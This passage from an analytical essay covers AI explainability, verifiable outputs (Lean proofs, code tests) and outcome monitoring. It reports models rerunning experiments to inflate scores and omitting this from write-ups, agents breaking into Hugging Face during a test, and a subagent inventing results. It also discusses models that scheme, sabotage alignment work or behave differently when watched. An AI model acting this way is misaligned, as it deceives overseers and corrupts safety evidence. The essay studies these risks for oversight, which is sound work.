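He also sees a problem with building AI that explains itself. To judge whether an explanation is acceptable, somebody has to know which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows this could write them into an ordinary program without using machine learning. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that people can agree on the considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might decide to look only at college grades and an admission test, and use past data to find the combination that best identifies talented students. This reply is right, but the result could be a formula with two weights that anyone can read. So it shows why machine learning can still be useful, but does little to justify opaque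 models.

Robbins is less careful about the uses he considers harmless. One is a model that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which it recognised with 93 percent accuracy, against 73 percent for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that the model can't cause harm, because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than without it, though he concedes in a footnote that operators might start to treat the lack of an alert as reassurance. With a model that examines moles for cancer, he counts an unnecessary biopsy as the harm from an error but overlooks the possibility that the model misses a cancer. These dangers are real, but they are reasons to measure the models' errors, since an explanation of the output would not help a caller who needs an ambulance.

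### What decision-makers need to know

Robbins would give the explanation mainly to the person using the model, who has to be able to overrule it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) develops this into an argument that even people who care only about outcomes should accept. Like Hatherley and colleagues, Buijsman starts from the gap between how accurate a model is and how good people's decisions are when they use it. He adds evidence that people are poor at judging when to follow a model.

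In one experiment he cites, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those working alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. Others answered first, then saw the output of a model that was 86 percent accurate and could change their answers. They were right 53.9 percent of the time, because they kept their original answer in 72 percent of disagreements with the model. People can also trust a model too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85 percent accurate model made worse choices than those with a 75 percent accurate one, and spent less time on each candidate.

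It is less clear that explanations would help. People's decisions improve little or not at all when researchers show them which inputs counted most, or what change would have altered the output. Buijsman points out that participants also get no better at predicting what the model will do, and concludes that these methods didn't really explain anything. That is plausible, but if so, the experiments can't show whether a genuine explanation would help. Results were better in a few studies whose explanations made the answer itself easier to check. For example, an outline around a suspicious shadow might help a radiologist check a diagnosis, whether or not the model responded to that shadow.

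Buijsman advises keeping opaque models away from the final decision. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests rather than a diagnosis. The doctor then diagnoses from test results that she understands. A health insurer lets a model approve straightforward claims and passes all others to employees, who assess them without seeing the model's output. Nobody needs an explanation for an approved claim, and any refusal comes from an employee who can explain it.

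A bank could do the same with loans. The arrangement depends on the employees deciding for themselves, which is difficult if they know the model did not approve any of the files on their desk. The model's bias could also persist in a milder form if applicants from one part of town got their money at once while equally reliable applicants elsewhere waited three weeks for a review.

### One loan, three kinds of reason

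Consider an applicant called Dana, who earns 40,000 a year and owes 20,000. The figures here are invented.

The bank might use a model simple enough to read, as Rudin recommended in 2019 for high-stakes decisions. The model gives one point for every 1,000 of income and subtracts one for every 1,000 of debt, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 25 points. As with the clinic's scoring rule, the explanation can't be false, because it is the rule itself. Dana has 20 points. She can earn 5,000 more, pay off 5,000 of her debt, or show that the bank counted a loan she has already repaid. She can also object to the rule, for instance because it treats a student loan like a gambling debt.

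Babic and colleagues also favour readable models where these work, but they note that it is hard to find one that performs as well as an opaque model on text, images or medical records. A loan decision based on a few dozen numbers is about the most favourable case for a readable model.

Now suppose the bank switches to an opaque model, which also refuses Dana. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested in 2018 that an institution could give a counterfactual statement without examining the model's internals. The bank's staff rerun Dana's application with higher and higher incomes until the model accepts it, at 45,000. They tell her, "With 5,000 more income you would have been accepted." The statement is true, because they tested it, and it gives her something to aim for.

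A counterfactual may also leave out what matters most. Suppose the model has learned to require 25 points from applicants in the south of the city, where Dana lives, but only 20 in the north. With a northern address, she would have got the loan on her present income. Both counterfactuals are true, and the bank chooses which one to send her. Earning the extra 5,000 also may not get her the loan, because the statement about income assumes that nothing else changes. If she earns it by taking a new job, her short time there may count against her, or the bank may have replaced the model by then.

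An explanation fitted afterwards goes further, since it is meant to show how much each factor counted. LIME, a widely used method, fits the kind of short formula described earlier, with a weight for each factor. As Babic and colleagues explain, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so Dana's formula will differ from her neighbour's. The bank would be giving them two different rules, neither of which it used to make its decisions.

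Another method, SHAP, uses a technique from game theory for dividing costs. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi that costs 10 dollars for Alice alone, 15 for Bob alone and 20 for both. Alice adds 10 dollars to the fare if she is counted first and 5 if she is counted second, so her share is the average, 7.50. Bob adds 15 or 10, so his share is 12.50. SHAP treats inputs such as income, debt and address as the passengers and the model's output as the fare. The shares always add up to the right total, but they don't show how the model combined the inputs.

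A fitted explanation can be convincing but wrong. Suppose the bank's model does not use income, and it refuses everyone from the south and accepts everyone else. Of 100 recent applicants, 50 live in the south, and 48 of these earn less than 45,000. Of the 50 in the north, 47 earn 45,000 or more. Analysts look for a formula that reproduces the model's decisions using income and debt but not address, perhaps because nobody thinks an address should matter. They find that "refuse anyone who earns less than 45,000" matches the model in 95 cases out of 100 (48 + 47), including Dana's. This reason would seem acceptable in a letter to her. But her income did not affect the decision, so if she gets a rise to 46,000 and applies again, the model will refuse her again.

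The five exceptions could show that the rule is false, but each of those applicants sees only their own case. A rule can match nearly all of a model's decisions and still give almost every applicant the wrong reason. This is a problem for Vredenburgh, who calls false explanations useless or harmful but would let institutions explain a complex model with simpler rules that are approximately true of it.

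The bank could have caught this mistake by rerunning Dana's application with a higher income, because the model would still have refused her. Changing her address would have revealed the real reason. When a model takes a few dozen inputs, a bank can learn a lot about the basis of a decision this way without looking inside the model. This is much harder if a large language model reads the whole application, including a letter from Dana, because there are endless ways to reword a letter and each one changes several things at once.

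Babic and colleagues would ask the bank to justify the decision instead of searching for the model's own reasons. They compare this with an appeals court, which examines whether the reasons in a judgment are sound, not what really moved the judge. The bank would have to show that refusing someone in Dana's position is defensible and that its refusals as a whole are fair. This works well for allocating scarce organs, their main example, where people mostly argue about the principle. It works less well for discrimination. The bank might have a sound case for refusing Dana and still have refused her because of her address, while lending to a northerner with the same finances. Checking all the refusals together would reveal the split between north and south, but it wouldn't tell Dana whether she would have got the loan with a northern address.

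### What the law requires in December 2026

American credit law comes closest to requiring that people be told the true basis of a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

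In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued a circular on what this means for complex algorithms. Under the circular, lenders could not use an algorithm that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and those that relied on fitted explanations had to be able to validate them. The Bureau withdrew this interpretation in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the Act and Regulation B remain in place, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. Konrad and colleagues cite these notices as evidence that people can contest decisions by opaque systems. The notices do give people something to contest, but as Dana's letter about her income shows, an applicant cannot tell from the notice whether the reason is true.

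Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device and is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that fails this condition is not banned, but it is regulated as a device. Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition, so a model that analyses hospital scans is a device even if a clinician can review the basis of its output.

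In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a sentencing score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The program's owner treated the weights as a trade secret, so neither Eric Loomis nor the judge could find out how it had arrived at his score. The court upheld his sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. It also required reports containing a score to carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy. Disclosure would have largely solved the problem with COMPAS, which was opaque because its owner kept it secret, but would not do the same for a model that nobody can interpret.

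The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, already gives people a right to some explanation of fully automated decisions about them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", though *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers dispute whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right in February 2025, in a case about a credit assessment. It held that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation, but that it might be enough to tell the person how different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual statement.

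Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it what role a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses.

Whether Dana could use this right today is uncertain. Article 86, like most of the Act, became applicable on 2 August 2026. But a July 2026 amendment (final text, Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amendment does not change Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally applies, but the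 classification it depends on does not yet.

Some systems may remain outside the Act for longer, because it will cover high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Before the amendment passed, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that this could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. For example, a private bank could avoid them by introducing a loan model in 2027 and never significantly changing its design.

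### When the true basis is necessary

Most of these rules require a contestable reason, not grade 1 understanding of a model. A contestable reason is one that the affected person can check and dispute, and if it turns out to be false, whoever gave it has to reconsider the decision. Suppose a loan officer reads Dana's file without seeing the model's output and refuses her because she has fewer than 25 points. The officer's reason is the true reason, and if Dana proves that she has 26, the bank must reconsider, regardless of how the model works.

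If the bank lets the model refuse loans, no officer has a reason for the refusal, so the bank needs to know what the model actually based it on. Otherwise the bank can't honestly name the factors it used, and it could give an acceptable reason for a refusal that had an unlawful basis. An interpretable model meets this requirement by design. An opaque model with a small, fixed set of inputs may come close if the bank systematically tests what changes its decisions. A large language model that reads free text can't currently meet the requirement, so it shouldn't yet be used to refuse applicants. The same model could be used to approve loans without this problem, as long as the applicants it doesn't approve get a decision made independently of it.

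The same reasoning applies to dismissing a teacher or stopping someone's benefits. In medicine, a contestable reason is usually enough, because the patient wants to know whether she has the disease. Her doctor can check with a biopsy or a second reading of the scan, neither of which depends on how the model reached its conclusion. If a hospital lets the model report scans on its own, the main worry is how many tumours it misses.

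Using a model to sentence a defendant would require at least grade 1, and the defendant should also have been able to know the rules before he acted. *Loomis* avoids these requirements because the judge must have independent reasons for the sentence. But a judge who has seen a high score may settle on a long sentence and find the reasons afterwards, and nobody reading her judgment could tell. Withholding the score until she has decided would prevent this, though the score would then be of very little use.

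## Tasks whose results can be checked

Unlike a loan decision, a mathematical proof contains its own justification. If every step in a model's proof is valid, the theorem is true, whatever happened inside the model. Likewise, people don't need to understand a model if somebody can check each result before it takes effect, because they aren't relying on the model to be right.

Checking results only works if the check covers everything that matters about the result and doesn't depend on the model that produced it. The check also has to happen before the result is used, which rules out tasks whose results people can observe only after use. And checking the result doesn't cover what the model does while it is working. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test run by another company at the time, and even careful grading of their answers would not have prevented the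 break-in.

### Formal, empirical and institutional verifiers

A verifier is whatever checks an output. Konrad and colleagues distinguish three classes, which settle different things.

A formal verifier, such as a proof checker or a program that enforces the rules of chess, determines conclusively whether an output obeys a set of exact rules, but it doesn't check anything else about the output.

Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials, repeated experiments and software tests, rely on observation. They show how well something works only under the conditions tested, so some chance of error remains.

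Institutional verifiers, which Konrad and colleagues call social-normative, include courts, licensing boards and the loan officer who reviews Dana's file. They settle whether a decision is acceptable under agreed rules and who is accountable for it, but they are much less reliable at settling what is true. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

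### How a computer checks a proof

The clearest case for delegating without understanding is a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 at Microsoft, for proving that software was correct, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. Checking a proof takes four steps:

1. Somebody states the theorem in Lean, where every term has an exact definition.
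2. A person or a model writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean translates the proof into elementary inferences.
4. A small program called the kernel compares each inference with a fixed list of logical rules. If a single one breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

An even number is twice a whole number, so a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can write them as 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers. Their sum is 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m), and this is even because k + m is a whole number. A proof assistant's kernel checks that each line follows from the definition of "even", a rule of arithmetic or an earlier line. If a model wrote 2(k × m) instead of 2(k + m), the kernel would reject that line, however confident the surrounding text sounded.

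Only the kernel that checks the proof has to be trustworthy. The model can guess, make many false starts or reason in ways no mathematician would recognise, because none of this affects whether the final proof passes.

In October 2026 an internal OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c greater than zero. The OpenAI system found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n × log log n / √(log n). For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than cn, however small c is.

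OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the paper. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the original.

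Anthropic published a separate refutation that an internal Claude model had discovered, and it also has a Lean proof. The page for Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". Nobody could explain the model's computation, and people only partly understood its proof, but neither gap is a reason to doubt the theorem.

Some mathematicians already withhold results until a proof checker has verified them. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on the equations of fluid flow from work with Levent Alpöge, all with Lean-verified proofs. He held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

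### What people still have to check

The kernel can check that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A model could therefore prove that a − b is at least 0 for all natural numbers a and b. The kernel would accept the proof, and anyone who assumed the theorem used ordinary subtraction would believe something false.

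People therefore have to read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses, but not the proof. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) makes this point about the 3-SAT result, and notes that the theorem neither shows that P equals NP nor offers a practical shortcut for every hard problem. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the 3-SAT paper does. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but Lean's kernel has checked only the weaker one.

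The statement is harder to judge when the theorem is about physics. To prove formally that a physical theory is mathematically well defined, someone must first turn "the theory exists" into a list of exact mathematical properties, and only experts in the subject can tell whether the list is right. The kernel would accept a valid proof even if the list were wrong.

The checker also has to be sound. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but the kernel is small enough for people to examine, and others can write a second one independently. Lean also lets an author assume a statement without proving it. It can list every such assumption, but somebody has to read the list. If a capable agent produced the proof, its owner should run the checker on a machine the agent can't alter.

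Another limit is how much people can express formally with reasonable effort. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a classic proof whose main argument Claude could formalise without much trouble. One step needed n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1, which fails for some small n (with k = 2 and n = 3 it is 9/8), so short inputs needed separate treatment that authors skip in written proofs. The real difficulty was proving in Lean that a computer can carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time. This was very complicated, though the fact is so obvious that the original account had left it out. But the limit is moving quickly. The author had used a result in the same field as an example of one without a formal proof, and OpenAI released a Lean proof of it before the post appeared.

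### Code that passes its tests

De Moura's original aim, proving that software is correct, requires an exact description of what the software should do. Most software has no such description, so programmers run tests instead.

Suppose a model writes a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and its tests cover 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year would pass all four tests but be wrong about 2100, which is not a leap year. Tests like these catch many errors, but the people who rely on them need to know how many they miss.

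Let q be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and m the share of those wrong outputs that the check misses. If the check accepts every correct output, the share of wrong results among those it accepts is

qm / (1 − q + qm)

If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong (q = 0.2) and the tests miss a tenth of those (m = 0.1), they accept 800 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, so 2.4 percent of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the tests miss half (m = 0.5), they accept 100 wrong outputs, and the share rises to 11 percent. If they miss none (m = 0), the share is zero for any q below 1. This is the algebraic form of this section's principle that it doesn't matter how bad the model is if the check is perfect.

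When the check is imperfect, the model's error rate matters a great deal. Suppose a task is so hard that the model gets it wrong 99 times in 100, and the task's owner lets it retry until the tests pass. Of 1,000 attempts, 10 are correct and 990 are wrong. If the tests accept a tenth of wrong answers (m = 0.1), they pass 99 of those 990, so 91 percent of what passes is wrong (99 out of 109), even though the tests are as good as before. Retrying is therefore safe for formal proofs but risky for code that only has to pass a test suite.

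The value of m also depends on who writes the tests. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), people at the leading AI companies increasingly have AI systems write the code, write the tests and check the code. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year may well write a test that counts 2100 as one. For errors of this kind, m is close to 1 unless a person or model that doesn't make the same mistake writes the tests.

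Training a model against a check tends to raise m. A wrong output that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces both and discourages only the errors that the check catches. Of the earlier 1,000 outputs, 180 were wrong and caught, and 20 were wrong and missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after training 30 are wrong and caught, and 60 are wrong and missed. The model now makes fewer than half as many errors (q = 0.09), but the check misses two thirds of them. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would see it improve from 82 to 97 percent, even though the share of wrong results among accepted outputs rose from 2.4 to 6.2 percent.

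Checks that rely on a person's judgement have a similar problem. Wen and colleagues, cited by Konrad and colleagues, found that training a model on human feedback can make its wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them, both on difficult questions and on programming tasks.

An organisation that relies on a check should therefore measure m, and measure it again after each round of training. It can plant known errors and count how many pass, or have experts examine a random sample of accepted outputs much more thoroughly than usual. It should also keep at least one check that the developers never use in training.

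### When the result is research

Research is harder to check than code because the checker must also judge whether the work was worth doing. In two studies from 2026, models carried out whole research projects and went wrong in different ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, cut them off from the internet and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the human paper. Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

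The write-ups gave a better impression than this. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. If a useless method's scores vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above the method's true level. The transcripts showed that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. Both also barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Epoch discovered this because its staff could read the transcripts and examine the experiments. A reviewer with only the write-ups would have had little reason to suspect it.

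Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no score to inflate. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

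The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings. One author called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. In five cases a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result, and the agent in charge caught all five. An honest model can still mislead readers by drawing a broad conclusion from a few poor experiments.

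The agents also had AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that Kirgis and colleagues later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, another 2026 study, warns against trusting that tool on its own. If a model can choose among several reviewers, the most lenient one determines whether its work passes.

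Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Stronger models have come out since, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch tried six models, including these two, on its own staff's work in November, none met the standard it sets for employees.

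In these studies, reviewing an agent's paper properly took days of work by people who had spent months on the same question. An organisation that delegates a thousand such projects will not have a reviewer like this for each one, so in practice it must either check a few properly or check them all badly.

### Delegating alignment research

The last of the five running examples combines these difficulties with much higher stakes. Developers can try again if a model's mistake spoils an ordinary training run, but they may not be able to if it spoils the evidence that the next model is safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that people should try to delegate this work, because human researchers may not be able to finish it in time themselves.

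He distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through its claims, or can check its authors' reputations and who reviewed it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. An employer's code review may catch every innocent mistake but miss bugs that an employee has deliberately hidden. The review is still adequate if the employer has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

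How far people can get by judging outputs depends on the kind of research, and Carlsmith sorts alignment research accordingly:

- Some of it improves a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. This is the easiest to evaluate, although a model can learn to satisfy the measurement instead of solving the problem.
- Much of it resembles ordinary science. Researchers run an experiment, interpret it and test the interpretation with another. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic here, because scientists have a good record of judging such work and experiments on models are quick to repeat.
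- Some of it is conceptual, such as identifying a new way in which a model could be dangerous or assembling evidence into an overall argument that it is safe. People can evaluate this only by thinking and arguing about it, and in fields that work this way, such as philosophy, they often go on disagreeing.

AI can help with the evaluation. For instance, a model can divide a hard question into easier ones, or two models can argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this can make up for a complete lack of expertise. He doesn't expect a crowd of untrained online workers to judge new string theory correctly, however well the task is divided.

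When outputs are hard to judge, researchers have to rely more on what they know about the process that produced them. They can train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems that they can't check. Carlsmith proposes delegating the experimental work first, using it to improve these methods, and then relying on them for the conceptual work.

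If the model may be deceiving its evaluators, however, success on the checkable problems proves little, because a model trying to gain trust would do well on those anyway. Sabotage is also much harder to catch than error, since the saboteur can choose mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss. An organisation that planted ordinary bugs and found m = 0.1 has learned almost nothing about m for deliberate bugs, which could be close to 1. Carlsmith notes that science achieved its good record mostly without reviewers having to withstand sabotage. Even a perfect check can't show that a model is deliberately handing in worse work than it could produce.

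He sees three ways forward. Models good enough for the work may turn out not to scheme, researchers may find ways to detect and prevent scheming, or people may get useful work out of a scheming model by checking everything it produces and blocking its other opportunities to do harm. He finds the last option frightening and would use it only temporarily, to produce research that could rule out scheming in later models. This option depends almost entirely on strong checks of the output, so it suits experiments and proofs better than conceptual work.

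Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are less hopeful even about models that aren't deceiving anyone. They argue that alignment research contains many tasks without clear criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so the results will contain undetected errors and could lead to a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong. If an assessment needs ten results to be correct, and each has an independent 2.4 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one is wrong. If the results shared errors, that chance would be lower, but the errors would be harder to discover, as with the thousand clinics.

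Their argument weakens the optimistic part of Carlsmith's plan, because experimental results also have to be interpreted and combined, as the two rejected papers showed. It doesn't rule out delegating the parts that others can check separately, such as proving a theorem about a training method or running an experiment that a second team repeats from the raw data. But no existing verifier can settle whether the successor is safe before the successor is put to use. People would have to trust the process, which would require at least grade 2 evidence that the model doing the research has no hidden objective.

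## What monitoring outcomes can show

Outcome monitoring means judging a system in use by the results of its decisions, without looking inside it. For example, a hospital can record what a model reports about each scan, find out later which patients were ill, and stop using the model if it misses too many of them. Checking each report before acting on it would require a radiologist to read the scan too, which would leave little of the work delegated. Outcome monitoring suits models that nobody can interpret, provided that the record is long enough and that failures show up in it.

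### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model has read n scans without a mistake, and each scan independently carries the same chance p of a mistake. The chance of n correct readings in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. When pn reaches 3, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. So if the failure rate were above 3/n, a record with no mistakes would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

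After 10,000 scans without a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 10,000. The hospital would need about 3 million such scans to lower the bound to one in a million, which would take 41 years at 200 scans a day. One mistake in n scans raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two mistakes raise it to 6.3/n.

Common errors are much easier to measure. If the model misreads 200 of 10,000 scans, the hospital knows the error rate is about 2 percent, give or take 0.3 percentage points. It can compare this with its radiologists' error rate when deciding whether to delegate the task.

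The n in the formula has to count only the cases in which the failure could have happened. For missed cancers, those are the scans that show a cancer. If 1 percent of patients have cancer, 10,000 scans contain 100 cancers, and a model that found all 100 could still miss 3 percent of cancers in future. If a rare tumour appears in 10 of the scans, a model that found all 10 could still miss about a quarter of such tumours (26 percent by the exact formula, used here because the number is so small).

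### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Engineers have long required life-critical flight software to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, showing that software meets this standard takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one system.

Butler and Finelli examined ways around this number in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example set a stricter limit, a one in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

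Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the improvement would continue at the same pace. On that assumption, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another idea is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote, but nobody can assume that the programs will fail independently. If they did, and each failed once in a million inputs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Companies that have several AI models vote on a decision face the same problem.

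Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that makes few decisions in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. A model that reads scans resembles the second system, since a company can run it on millions of stored scans in a short time, but someone still has to know the right answer for each scan.

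Widely used models can accumulate operating hours much faster than the flight software of the 1990s could. An assistant running in 10 million places at once would accumulate 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. Those hours would provide real evidence about failures that occur independently and that people notice. But the evidence would come too late to protect the first users, and it would reveal little about a flaw that appears everywhere on the same day.

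Also in 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini expressed the limit in a way that is easier to apply. If a system has run for a time t without failing, and people knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, the odds that it will run for another t without failing are about even. The derivation assumes that every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. After t hours without failure, high rates are less plausible, and the chance of a further s hours without failure is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. A company whose model has run its servers for a year without disaster can give even odds on the next year. It would need 99 years without disaster to be 99 percent sure of one more.

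The even odds assume no prior knowledge of how often the system fails. People who already had good grounds to expect few failures, such as long experience with nearly identical systems, could be more confident after the same year without failures. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, though, almost all of the confidence has to come from those prior grounds. Mechanistic evidence about a model's internals could in principle supply some of them, but nobody can yet turn such evidence into a failure rate.

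Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How a clean record can mislead

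All of these calculations assume that the mix of cases and the model stay the same, that failures are independent, and that somebody notices every failure. Any of these assumptions can be wrong in a hospital.

The cases a model handles change over time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change. In covariate shift the inputs change, for instance because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients. Ten thousand scans read without error from the old scanner are weak evidence about how the model will do with the new one. In label shift a disease becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift the correct answer for the same input changes, perhaps because new guidelines have changed what counts as a disease.

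The count of monitored cases starts again each time the model is updated. A hospital that reads 200 scans a day and gets a new version every six months collects about 36,000 scans per version. Even if it records no failures, that is too few to show that a version fails less often than about once in 12,000 scans. The old record remains partly useful if the supplier runs both versions on the same stored scans. The old results still apply where the versions agree, and radiologists can concentrate on the scans where they differ. But this comparison covers only the kinds of scan that were stored.

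Outcomes may become known late or never, and the missing ones tend to be the model's failures. Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and flags 90 of those 100 along with 200 healthy people. Doctors examine everyone it flagged, so they discover the 200 false alarms within weeks. The 10 patients with cancer whom it missed go home. If three of them return with symptoms in the first year, the hospital's records will show that the model found 90 of 93 cancers, or 97 percent, when it actually found 90 percent.

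The hospital could have radiologists re-read some of the 9,710 scans that the model passed as healthy. If they pick 500 at random, there is a 60 percent chance that the sample contains none of the missed cancers. If they find none, the upper bound is still 3 missed cancers per 500 scans, or 58 across all 9,710. The model might then have found only 90 of 148 cancers, or 61 percent. To learn much about what the model misses, the hospital has to re-read thousands of scans or follow up the patients for years. By then, the supplier may have replaced the model several times.

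A bank eventually learns which of its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can find out only by lending to a random few of them and accepting the losses.

Failures also cluster. If a flaw appears only with certain types of scanner, the strength of the evidence depends on how many types the record covers. Ten thousand scans without a failure, taken on 20 types, rule out only a flaw that affects more than about 14 percent of types.

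Finally, a model that can recognise tests might also recognise when people are watching the results. This is less likely when monitoring real use than when testing, because people are recording the model's ordinary work. But a model that waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave would still have a clean record until that opportunity came.

### The low-stakes setting

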